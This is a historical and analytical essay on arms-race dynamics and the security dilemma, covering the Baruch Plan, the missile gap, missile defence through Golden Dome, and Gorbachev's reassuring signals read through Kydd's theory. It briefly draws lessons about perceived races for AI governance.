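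This arrangement was meant to make inspection easier. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who finds a nation running one has to guess what that nation intends. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, anyone else running one would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. In Jervis's terms, Baruch was trying to create by law the distinguishability that the technology lacked. Inspectors would also have free access to look for secret work.

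The most controversial part of Baruch's plan was punishment. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure" penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect violators. His reason was that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate would use up the warning time.

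The system would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Until then it would release only as much information as each stage required.

### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed this order. Every signatory would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violations. One committee would then discuss exchanging scientific information, and another would discuss how to prevent harmful uses. According to the NZ Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

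| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| **What comes first** | International control | A ban on atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| **Dangerous plants** | Owned or managed by the Authority | Left in national hands |
| **Inspection** | By the Authority, with free access | Not in the draft treaty |
| **Punishment** | International, with no veto | National laws, plus Security Council action subject to veto |

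The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, so it would have given up nothing at first under the ban, and nobody could have checked whether it was secretly building some. At the end of July Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The proposal moved closer to the American position on inspection but left the veto in place.

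### How the offer looked in Moscow

Washington considered its offer generous because no state had ever volunteered to give up such a powerful weapon. But if the agreement had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would already have stopped its own bomb programme, opened its territory and revealed where its uranium was. The United States would still have had its bombs, and would have known far more about Soviet industry. Gromyko's sequence had the same commitment problem but put the risk on the United States. If his treaty had collapsed after three months, the United States would already have destroyed its arsenal, while the Soviet Union might have continued its programme in secret.

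The Soviet Union also had reason to distrust the proposed Authority. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN, so an Authority whose decisions could not be vetoed might act as an American instrument. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that the American plan aimed at a monopoly for one country and put off the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely. At the Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he called the Authority "a sort of international trust" that American companies would run. These complaints were partly propaganda, but the fear of being outvoted was realistic. In December 1946, ten of the Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members had voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto,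 and it went no further.

The United States could have sent a costly signal by halting bomb production during the talks. Instead, it increased its stockpile from two bombs to nine in 1946 and exploded two others at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, weeks after Baruch's speech.

### Whether the offer was sincere

The US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion between Baruch's team and senior officers on 22 August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Kenney wanted to keep a stockpile for use on behalf of the Security Council. Groves thought the plan's stages would take at least five years. He also wanted the talks to show the world that Russia had had every chance to accept, so that the United States would have public support for whatever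 it did if Russia refused. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, said they did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles.

Other remarks at the same meeting suggest that Baruch's team meant the offer. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another member of the team, preferred a world with no atomic bombs. He refused to consider a fallback plan because people would suspect that the Americans had made the first one unacceptable on purpose. Turner was willing to open every American factory to inspectors if other countries did the same. But the team seems to have meant the offer only on terms that would leave the United States armed if anything went wrong.

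Historians divide the blame differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises two recent accounts. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe a rare period in which influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly, until Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics eroded support. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. These accounts are compatible, since the first is mainly about American motives and the second about how Moscow interpreted them. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required.

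A better offer might not have changed the outcome. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko's recollection is therefore weak evidence of how Stalin would have responded if the United States had disarmed first, which it never offered to do.

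### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower on defence, warned that the United States was falling behind. According to a later account by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force, the Air Force and the CIA secretly forecast in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s.

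These numbers were frightening because the United States relied on bombers to retaliate, and they were kept at a limited number of bases. A few hundred missiles might have destroyed most of them on the ground. This was the situation Jervis called "doubly dangerous", in which offense has the advantage and an offensive posture can't be distinguished from a defensive one.

The forecasts were based largely on how many missiles Soviet factories could make. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the highest guesses by boasting that these factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The first Soviet ICBM was huge, slow to fuel and easy to destroy, so he built very few and waited for better designs. His bluff might deter an American attack, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles. American U-2 spy planes found no large deployment, but they had photographed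 only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The US Army and Navy doubted the high forecasts, but their doubts had little effect.

Satellite photographs established that the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. Ellsberg gives the number actually deployed as four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ICBMs.

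On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, let Moscow know in a speech that Washington had seen through the bluff. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and prompted him to test the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, nine days later. The speech cannot have prompted the test, because Khrushchev had already announced it on 17 October. The speech more plausibly contributed to his decision the next year to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, since he had too few ICBMs and could no longer bluff convincingly.

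### The American build-up

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Early in 1961, as president, he sped up production of the land-based Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris. He did not reverse course when the gap disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 missile submarines. Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that such totals were arbitrary, and blames rivalry between the armed services for much of the growth. General Thomas Power, who commanded the US bomber and missile force, suggested 10,000 Minuteman missiles to Kennedy.

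The number of American warheads also rose, from 5,543 in 1957 to 22,229 in 1961. NNSA, the US agency responsible for the stockpile, puts the peak at 31,255 in 1967. The missile gap cannot explain most of this growth. The stockpile had already more than doubled between 1955 and 1957, and many of the new warheads were for artillery, air defence and other battlefield uses.

In Richardson's equations, each state reacts to its rival's actual armaments, but the United States reacted to a forecast of Soviet missiles and kept building after the forecast proved wrong. The new American missiles were much harder for an attacker to destroy than the bombers, so the United States had less reason to fire early in a crisis. But to Soviet planners with only a few vulnerable missiles, hundreds of American ones could look like preparation for a disarming strike. The Soviet Union began a large build-up of its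 own in the mid-1960s and overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970.

### Belfield's warning and the reply

Belfield draws on both cases to warn AI researchers against assuming that they are in a race. He argues that scientists' fear of an imaginary rival brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the ICBM build-up by about five years. He speculates that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He advises scientists to find out whether the rival is really racing, to be suspicious of secrecy, and to remember that such projects depend on them.

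The United States had made its Atlas ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the missile gap had more effect on how many ICBMs it built than on when it got the first ones. Belfield also mentions an opposite case, in which the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb much sooner than the United States expected. When a reader objected that the essay focused on cases that suited its argument, Belfield replied that he meant it as a cautionary tale and was not claiming that false races are more common than real ones.

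Another reader, whom Belfield addresses as Christian, accused him of hindsight. Christian argued that nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the project. Belfield largely accepts this, calling the decisions of 1939-42 and 1957-59 defensible and saying the scientists were arguably right to join the Manhattan Project.

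Christian's reply justifies starting both programmes, but not continuing them for the original reason after the evidence changed. By the end of 1944 there was strong evidence that Germany would not have a bomb, and by late 1961 the United States knew that it was ahead in missiles. Continuing needed a new justification, such as ending the war with Japan or deterring a later Soviet build-up. Secrecy made the case for continuing harder to debate. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why he was leaving, and the 1961 estimate was classified above Top Secret.

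## Missile defence, from the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

A missile defence system tracks incoming warheads and fires interceptors to destroy them. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on these systems from the 1950s, but in the 1972 ABM Treaty they agreed to build almost none. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and began planning Golden Dome, a shield for the whole country, in 2025. Each government that built a shield described it as defensive, but its rival usually planned for the possibility that this was untrue.

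### Why a shield can threaten

Suppose two states have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of the warheads fired at it. If the rival attacks first with everything, 100 warheads get through, which is enough to wreck the country. If the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles on the ground, the rival fires its last 100, and only 10 warheads get through. Ten nuclear explosions could kill millions of people, but a reckless government might accept the risk. The shield stops more warheads in the first case, but it is more likely to change the outcome in the second, so it is most useful to a state that attacks first.

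The rival can calculate that, to land 100 warheads after an attack that destroyed 900 of its missiles, it would need 1,000 to survive, and so 1,900 to begin with. It could manage with fewer if it hid them better or added decoys, but it would have to respond somehow, even if the shield's owner meant never to strike first.

Two shields would be much less dangerous than one, but only if they were equally good and ready at the same time. Only 100 of the attacker's 1,000 warheads would get through, destroying about 90 of the rival's missiles. The rival could fire the remaining 910 in reply and land 91 warheads, almost as many as the attacker would have suffered by waiting.

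### McNamara and Kosygin

In 1966 the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American missile defence system called Nike-X. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued against using Nike-X to protect cities from a Soviet attack. He compared a light version, with extra protection for 25 cities at about $10 billion, and a heavy version, with extra protection for 50 cities at about $19 billion. The table gives his estimates of American deaths in an all-out war in 1976.

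| American deaths, in millions | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 80 |
| Light shield, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| Heavy shield, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| Light shield, 200 extra Soviet missiles | 90 | 75 |
| Heavy shield, 650 extra Soviet missiles | 75 | 70 |

McNamara expected the Soviet Union to base its response on the figures in the right-hand column. If Soviet planners thought their retaliation for an American first strike would kill only 5 million Americans, they could no longer count on it to deter such a strike, so they would build more missiles. The United States would then have spent $19 billion and still be vulnerable to catastrophe.

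The cost of the Soviet response depended on how many American deaths Moscow thought it needed to threaten. If 22 million was enough, the Soviet Union could offset every four dollars spent on the American shield with one dollar of missiles. At 44 million, the two sides' costs were equal. If Moscow was very cautious and wanted to threaten 66 million, it would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. But McNamara expected the shield to cost 50 to 100% more than the estimates. If the cost doubled, the Soviet response would be cheaper than the shield even at 66 million.

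The United States was itself reacting to the Soviet shield, which intelligence analysts expected to have at most 128 launchers around Moscow. In case the Soviets built a much larger shield, the United States was developing missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads. McNamara projected that it would have 6,931 warheads on 1,683 missiles in 1976.

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, disliked this way of thinking. In February 1967 he asked British ministers what kind of philosophy was concerned with killing people "in the cheapest possible way", according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He accepted that one side's shield would prompt the other to build new offensive weapons, but he thought nuclear war would become impossible if every country perfected its defences. He said that a country that built a shield without developing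 its offensive weapons was concerned with defence.

Kosygin's test is sensible, because a missile defence is most threatening when its owner can also strike first. But the Soviet Union failed it. American intelligence expected it to have between 800 and 1,100 intercontinental missiles by mid-1971, having earlier forecast 500 to 800 by mid-1970.

President Johnson brought McNamara to a summit with Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records Kosygin saying that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble. McNamara replied that he wanted to limit both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and wanted to settle the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East first. McNamara made his case at a lunch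 that broke up before he had finished. A Soviet diplomat later told an American official that the large audience had inhibited McNamara, according to a document published by the National Security Archive (1967).

That September McNamara made the argument in public. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) he said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that American security rested on being able to inflict this damage even after a surprise attack. He still announced that the United States would build a thin shield. His stated reason was that China might miscalculate once it had long-range missiles, but *Time* also reported heavy pressure on the administration to match the Soviet shield.

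### The ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. According to NTI, each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States soon closed its site in North Dakota.

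The ABM Treaty permitted two kinds of missile defence site, which protected leaders and missiles and so preserved each side's ability to retaliate. In Jervis's terms these sites were defensive, while a shield over every city would have been offensive because it would have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate.

The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and limited large radars. A nationwide shield would need such radars, which take years to build, so each country would have long warning if the other cheated. Each country used its own satellites to check on the other and could take complaints to a joint commission. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation at first but admitted it in 1989.

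Both governments had practical reasons to accept vulnerability. McNamara had warned that decoys could fool a shield, that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind its radars, and that nobody knew whether programmers could write software for such a complex battle. Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race against American technology after the US Senate narrowly approved a revised shield in 1969. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers, so a freeze would not leave it far behind. To accept vulnerability, each government needed only to conclude that building shields would cost money without making it safer.

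A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads. The United States kept adding warheads even though the treaty had ruled out the large Soviet shield they were meant to overwhelm. The Soviet Union also kept adding warheads.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, interceptors in orbit and other ways to destroy missiles in flight.

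Reagan admitted in the same speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive, as the extracts published by the Center for History and New Media show. Yet he was also asking Congress for the MX, an accurate ten-warhead missile able to destroy Soviet silos, so his programme failed Kosygin's test too. *Time* warned that it could be dangerous if either side came close to deploying a shield first.

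Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied four days later that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and that its shield would in effect disarm the Soviet Union. Some of his scientists were less worried and thought cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield. In 2017 the researcher Pavel Podvig concluded from Soviet documents that the leadership was seriously concerned but soon chose better missiles and anti-satellite weapons over a matching shield. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union still had interceptors around Moscow and was researching lasers of its own.

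### Able Archer and the war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet officials were already nervous. Since 1981 the KGB had had its officers abroad looking for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights on late in government offices. American Pershing II missiles, which could hit the western Soviet Union within minutes, were due to reach West Germany later that month.

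The strongest evidence of a dangerous scare is American intelligence that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during the exercise, and that some aircraft in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that Moscow had warned the KGB's London station of a possible attack. A 1990 review for the US president concluded that the exercise might have put US-Soviet relations "on a hair trigger".

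Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. In 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet leadership saw no real danger of imminent war and was using talk of one as propaganda. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth. Soviet-bloc intelligence services knew the exercise was coming and followed it closely, and no known record shows the Politburo discussing an expected attack. Gordievsky said that KGB officers often reported signs they did not believe in because Moscow had asked for them. The evidence better supports the view that the Soviet military took real precautions than the view that Soviet leaders were close to going to war, although many Soviet records remain closed.

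SDI was only a few months old and had no weapons to deploy, so it cannot have added much to the immediate fear of attack. But the scare affected Reagan. That November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

### The offer to share and the failure at Reykjavik

Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union mainly by offering to share the shield, and he seems to have been sincere. He first suggested this within days of announcing SDI and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Sharing could have removed most of the advantage of striking first, as the calculation with two shields shows.

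Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defence technology. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or machinery for dairies. Reagan could not bind a later president to hand over the world's most advanced military technology, and many of his own officials opposed the idea, partly because a working design would show Soviet engineers how to defeat it. Even if the offer was sincere, it was only a promise about the future, and Reagan gave up nothing by making it while there was no shield to share.

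Reagan and Gorbachev came close to an agreement at Reykjavik. They discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces within five years, and Reagan said he was willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Both were prepared to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. But Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory during those years, and Reagan refused because he thought this would kill the programme.

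Deep cuts would have made a shield more threatening, because interceptors that can stop 100 warheads stop a tenth of a 1,000-warhead attack but all of a 100-warhead one. Gorbachev would have been cutting his missiles while the United States developed a defence that could make the rest useless. Reagan wanted the shield as insurance in case someone cheated or a new nuclear power appeared, so each leader was asking the other to trust a future government.

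Gorbachev later made arms cuts without getting the limits on SDI that he had demanded. The United States ended the programme in 1993 without deploying a shield.

### The American withdrawal and Russia's new weapons

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He wanted a defence against states such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty's ban on sea-based, space-based and mobile systems was the main obstacle, as Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* explains. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the US withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

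The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Even if every one hit, they could stop only about 3% of the 1,550 deployed warheads Russia was allowed under its last arms treaty with the United States. The Russian government worried more about future interceptors, since no treaty now limited their number.

In March 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons that he presented as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed. Each was meant to go around or under American defences. Putin complained that nobody had listened to Russia before.

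The withdrawal does not fully explain these weapons. Sarmat, a heavy missile that Putin announced in the same speech, replaced an ageing Soviet one, and Avangard grew out of a glider project of the late 1980s that the Soviet Union had begun in response to SDI. American missile defence therefore influenced Russia's choice of weapons, even though Russia would have modernised its forces anyway.

### Golden Dome

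In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. Earlier American policy had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter those two countries and kept missile defence for smaller threats. The order set no limit on the number of interceptors. It also called for ways to destroy missiles before launch, which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from preparations for a first strike.

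The planned system, called Golden Dome, would add to existing defences on land and at sea and put sensors, and possibly interceptors, into orbit. Its first stage, due by 2028, has the narrower purpose of deterring a surprise "decapitation" strike on American leaders and a limited attack by a state such as North Korea, as El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports. A second stage, due in 2035, would add new sensors and lasers or other directed-energy weapons.

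Protecting leaders long enough for them to order retaliation is a defensive aim in Jervis's sense, and the ABM Treaty allowed a site around each capital for much the same purpose. But Russia and China cannot be sure that the United States will stop at the first stage, and Trump's order calls for it to go much further. Even some proposals for a smaller shield would not reassure them. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* lists, among the aims that some experts suggest, defence against a "ragged retaliation", meaning one by an enemy that has already lost much of its force, as in the case where only 10 warheads get through.

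Interceptors in orbit would be the most ambitious part of Golden Dome and probably the most expensive. They have to hit a missile within a few minutes of launch, but most are out of range at any moment because satellites in low orbit keep moving. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society panel's estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuelled missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors. Stopping ten such missiles launched together from one place might therefore take 16,000. At that ratio, a rival could overwhelm the orbital layer far more cheaply than the United States could expand it.

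Cost estimates differ mainly because they assume different systems. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets Trump's order. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates $3.6 trillion over the same period, according to Wilkins. By April 2026 Congress had provided about $22.9 billion, roughly an eighth of Guetlein's total. In late November the administration asked for another $5 billion, according to *美媒：SpaceX被踢出“金穹”系统太空导弹拦截器研发竞标* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

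Work on the orbital interceptors was still at an early stage at the end of 2026. The Space Force had awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies. After the first tests of components such as early software and propulsion systems, the Pentagon dropped several companies from parts of the competition, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX was cut from the software contest but stayed in the hardware one. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports that Guetlein has said he will abandon the orbital interceptors if they cost too much, and that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, also have doubts about the system's cost and the need for it.

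### The Russian and Chinese responses and the American reply

Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. They objected to weapons in space and to plans to destroy missiles before launch, and said the project ignored the link between offensive and defensive arms. McNamara had made a similar argument against Soviet defences in 1967. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo the offer. A month later Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon.

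The United States replies that missile defences attack nobody, and that Russia and China were expanding their forces and building their own missile defences anyway. The timing supports part of this, since Golden Dome cannot have caused a Chinese build-up that began before it. In 2021, more than three years before Trump's order, the Pentagon forecast that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from a little over 200 in 2020. Satellite photographs had already shown about 300 new missile silos in the Chinese desert.

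Earlier American defences may still have contributed to China's missile build-up. If a first strike had left China with 20 long-range missiles, the United States could have fired two of its 44 interceptors at each. This gave China good reason to want more missiles, though it may also have wanted them for prestige or to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

The American argument also does not rule out that Golden Dome will have an effect from now on. A state that expects to need more missiles in 2035 has to start building them years earlier, before it knows whether the United States will build the orbital interceptors or cancel them. During the missile gap, the United States built missiles in response to a forecast of Soviet forces that proved wrong. Russia and China could likewise build missiles in response to interceptors that may never be deployed.

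## Gorbachev's signals of defensive intent, 1985-1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and spent much of the next six years trying to convince the United States and its allies that his country did not mean to attack them. He largely succeeded. President Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, said in 1988 that the phrase belonged to another era. But throughout those years Soviet laboratories secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty.

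### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev began with a moratorium on nuclear tests. It took effect on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union invited the United States to stop testing too, but it refused. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times and ended it in February 1987, by which time the United States had carried out more than 20 tests. In 1986 he also let a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

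In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile three-warhead missiles that threatened Western Europe and Asia. To get the treaty, Gorbachev had dropped his demand for limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative.

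The INF Treaty also let each country send inspectors to the other, which Soviet governments had resisted since the Baruch Plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 129 American teams helped inspect the destruction of missiles in the first three years. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

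In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet forces would leave Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union had invaded in 1979. The last of about 100,000 troops left a year later.

Gorbachev made his most dramatic offer on 7 December 1988. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, he said that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years and ask for nothing in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and also pull out assault landing and river-crossing units. In all, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those three countries. Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. Documents published by the National Security Archive indicate that as late as that summer, Soviet officials saw these cuts as half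 of a bargain with NATO.

### Why river-crossing units mattered

A cut of 500,000 people was only about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, which had about 5.1 million. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, asked whether Gorbachev would disband combat units or construction brigades. A general cut is weak evidence of peaceful aims, because an aggressive state might also shed its least useful soldiers to save money.

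Withdrawing river-crossing equipment was a clearer signal of defensive intent. An army invading West Germany would have had to cross several rivers, and NATO would have blown up the bridges in its path. Without bridging units near the front, the tanks would have had to stop at the first broken bridge. A defending army needs some of this equipment to move reserves and counter-attack, but it can mostly use the bridges it already holds. Removing the units therefore weakened the Soviet ability to attack much more than the ability to defend. So did removing tank divisions based far forward, which could have begun a surprise attack before NATO's reinforcements arrived from North America. In Jervis's terms, Gorbachev was making a defensive Soviet posture easier to distinguish from an offensive one.

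William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, welcomed Gorbachev's force cuts but told Parliament that they would reduce the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and artillery only from about 3:1 to 2.5:1, according to Hansard (1988). A Soviet general staff spokesman said that foreign observers and journalists could watch the withdrawals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988). Observers could confirm that the tanks had left but not that they would never return, although a return would have given NATO some warning.

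### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used Gorbachev's policy to illustrate a general theory of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A reassuring signal has to involve enough sacrifice or risk that an aggressive state would refuse to send it, but not so much that a defensive state would refuse too. Kydd's central result is that such signals exist if defensive states are more willing than aggressive ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

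A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two states each think it 50% likely that the other is defensive. They gain or lose as follows:

| | Defensive state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 10 | 4 |
| It arms, its rival shows restraint | 6 | 8 |
| It shows restraint, its rival arms | −10 | −10 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |

If everything depends on a single decision, even a defensive state will arm, because restraint is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 to it and arming is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3.

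Now suppose they decide in two steps, with only part of the stakes at risk in the first. A defensive state shows restraint in the second step only if its rival did so in the first. An aggressive state can therefore show restraint at first, win its rival's trust and then exploit it. The next table gives each state's expected gain over both steps, assuming that defensive rivals start with restraint and aggressive ones start by arming.

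| Share of the stakes in the first step | Defensive state starts with restraint | Defensive state starts by arming | Aggressive state starts with restraint | Aggressive state starts by arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **4.5** | 0.3 | **3.3** | 0.4 |
| 50% | **2.5** | 1.5 | 0.5 | **2.0** |
| 80% | 1.0 | **2.4** | −1.6 | **3.2** |

If the first step is small, an aggressive state does better by pretending to be defensive, so restraint doesn't reveal which kind of state it is. A defensive state won't risk a very large first step. With a first step of 50%, only a defensive state shows restraint, so two states that both show it can trust each other with the rest. The useful range in this example is about 36% to 62%. If each state initially thinks the other is only 20% likely to be defensive, the range falls to about 15% to 22%, so very suspicious rivals have to begin with smaller steps. Yoder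 and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported results that largely support it.

Gorbachev's moratorium resembles the 10% step. The Soviet Union could resume testing at any time, and an aggressive Soviet leader would also have wanted to stop American tests, some of which were for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The INF Treaty required a greater sacrifice, since the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of modern missiles in front of American inspectors. Even so, an aggressive state might have accepted the treaty to remove the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, especially since Soviet long-range missiles could still hit the same European targets.

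The 1988 cuts fit Kydd's theory best. They weakened the forces the Soviet Union would have needed for a surprise attack in Europe, but a defensive Soviet Union could accept them because its nuclear weapons still deterred an invasion. The following year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, although he could have sent in the army. An aggressive leader would hardly have done that, and a later leader could not easily have reversed it.

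### How American officials changed their minds

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how leaders judge an adversary's intentions. Its cases are American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany.

Until mid-1987, Reagan thought Soviet aims were expansionist. Gorbachev's acceptance of the INF Treaty began to change Reagan's mind. So did the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and a Communist Party conference, both in the first half of 1988. At the conference, Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary. George Shultz, the secretary of state, changed his mind over the same period.

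Reagan also relied on evidence that required very little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him, and was impressed when people whose release he had privately requested were allowed to emigrate. Reagan and Shultz had mostly changed their minds before the UN speech, so the troop cuts cannot have persuaded them.

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, never changed his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs.

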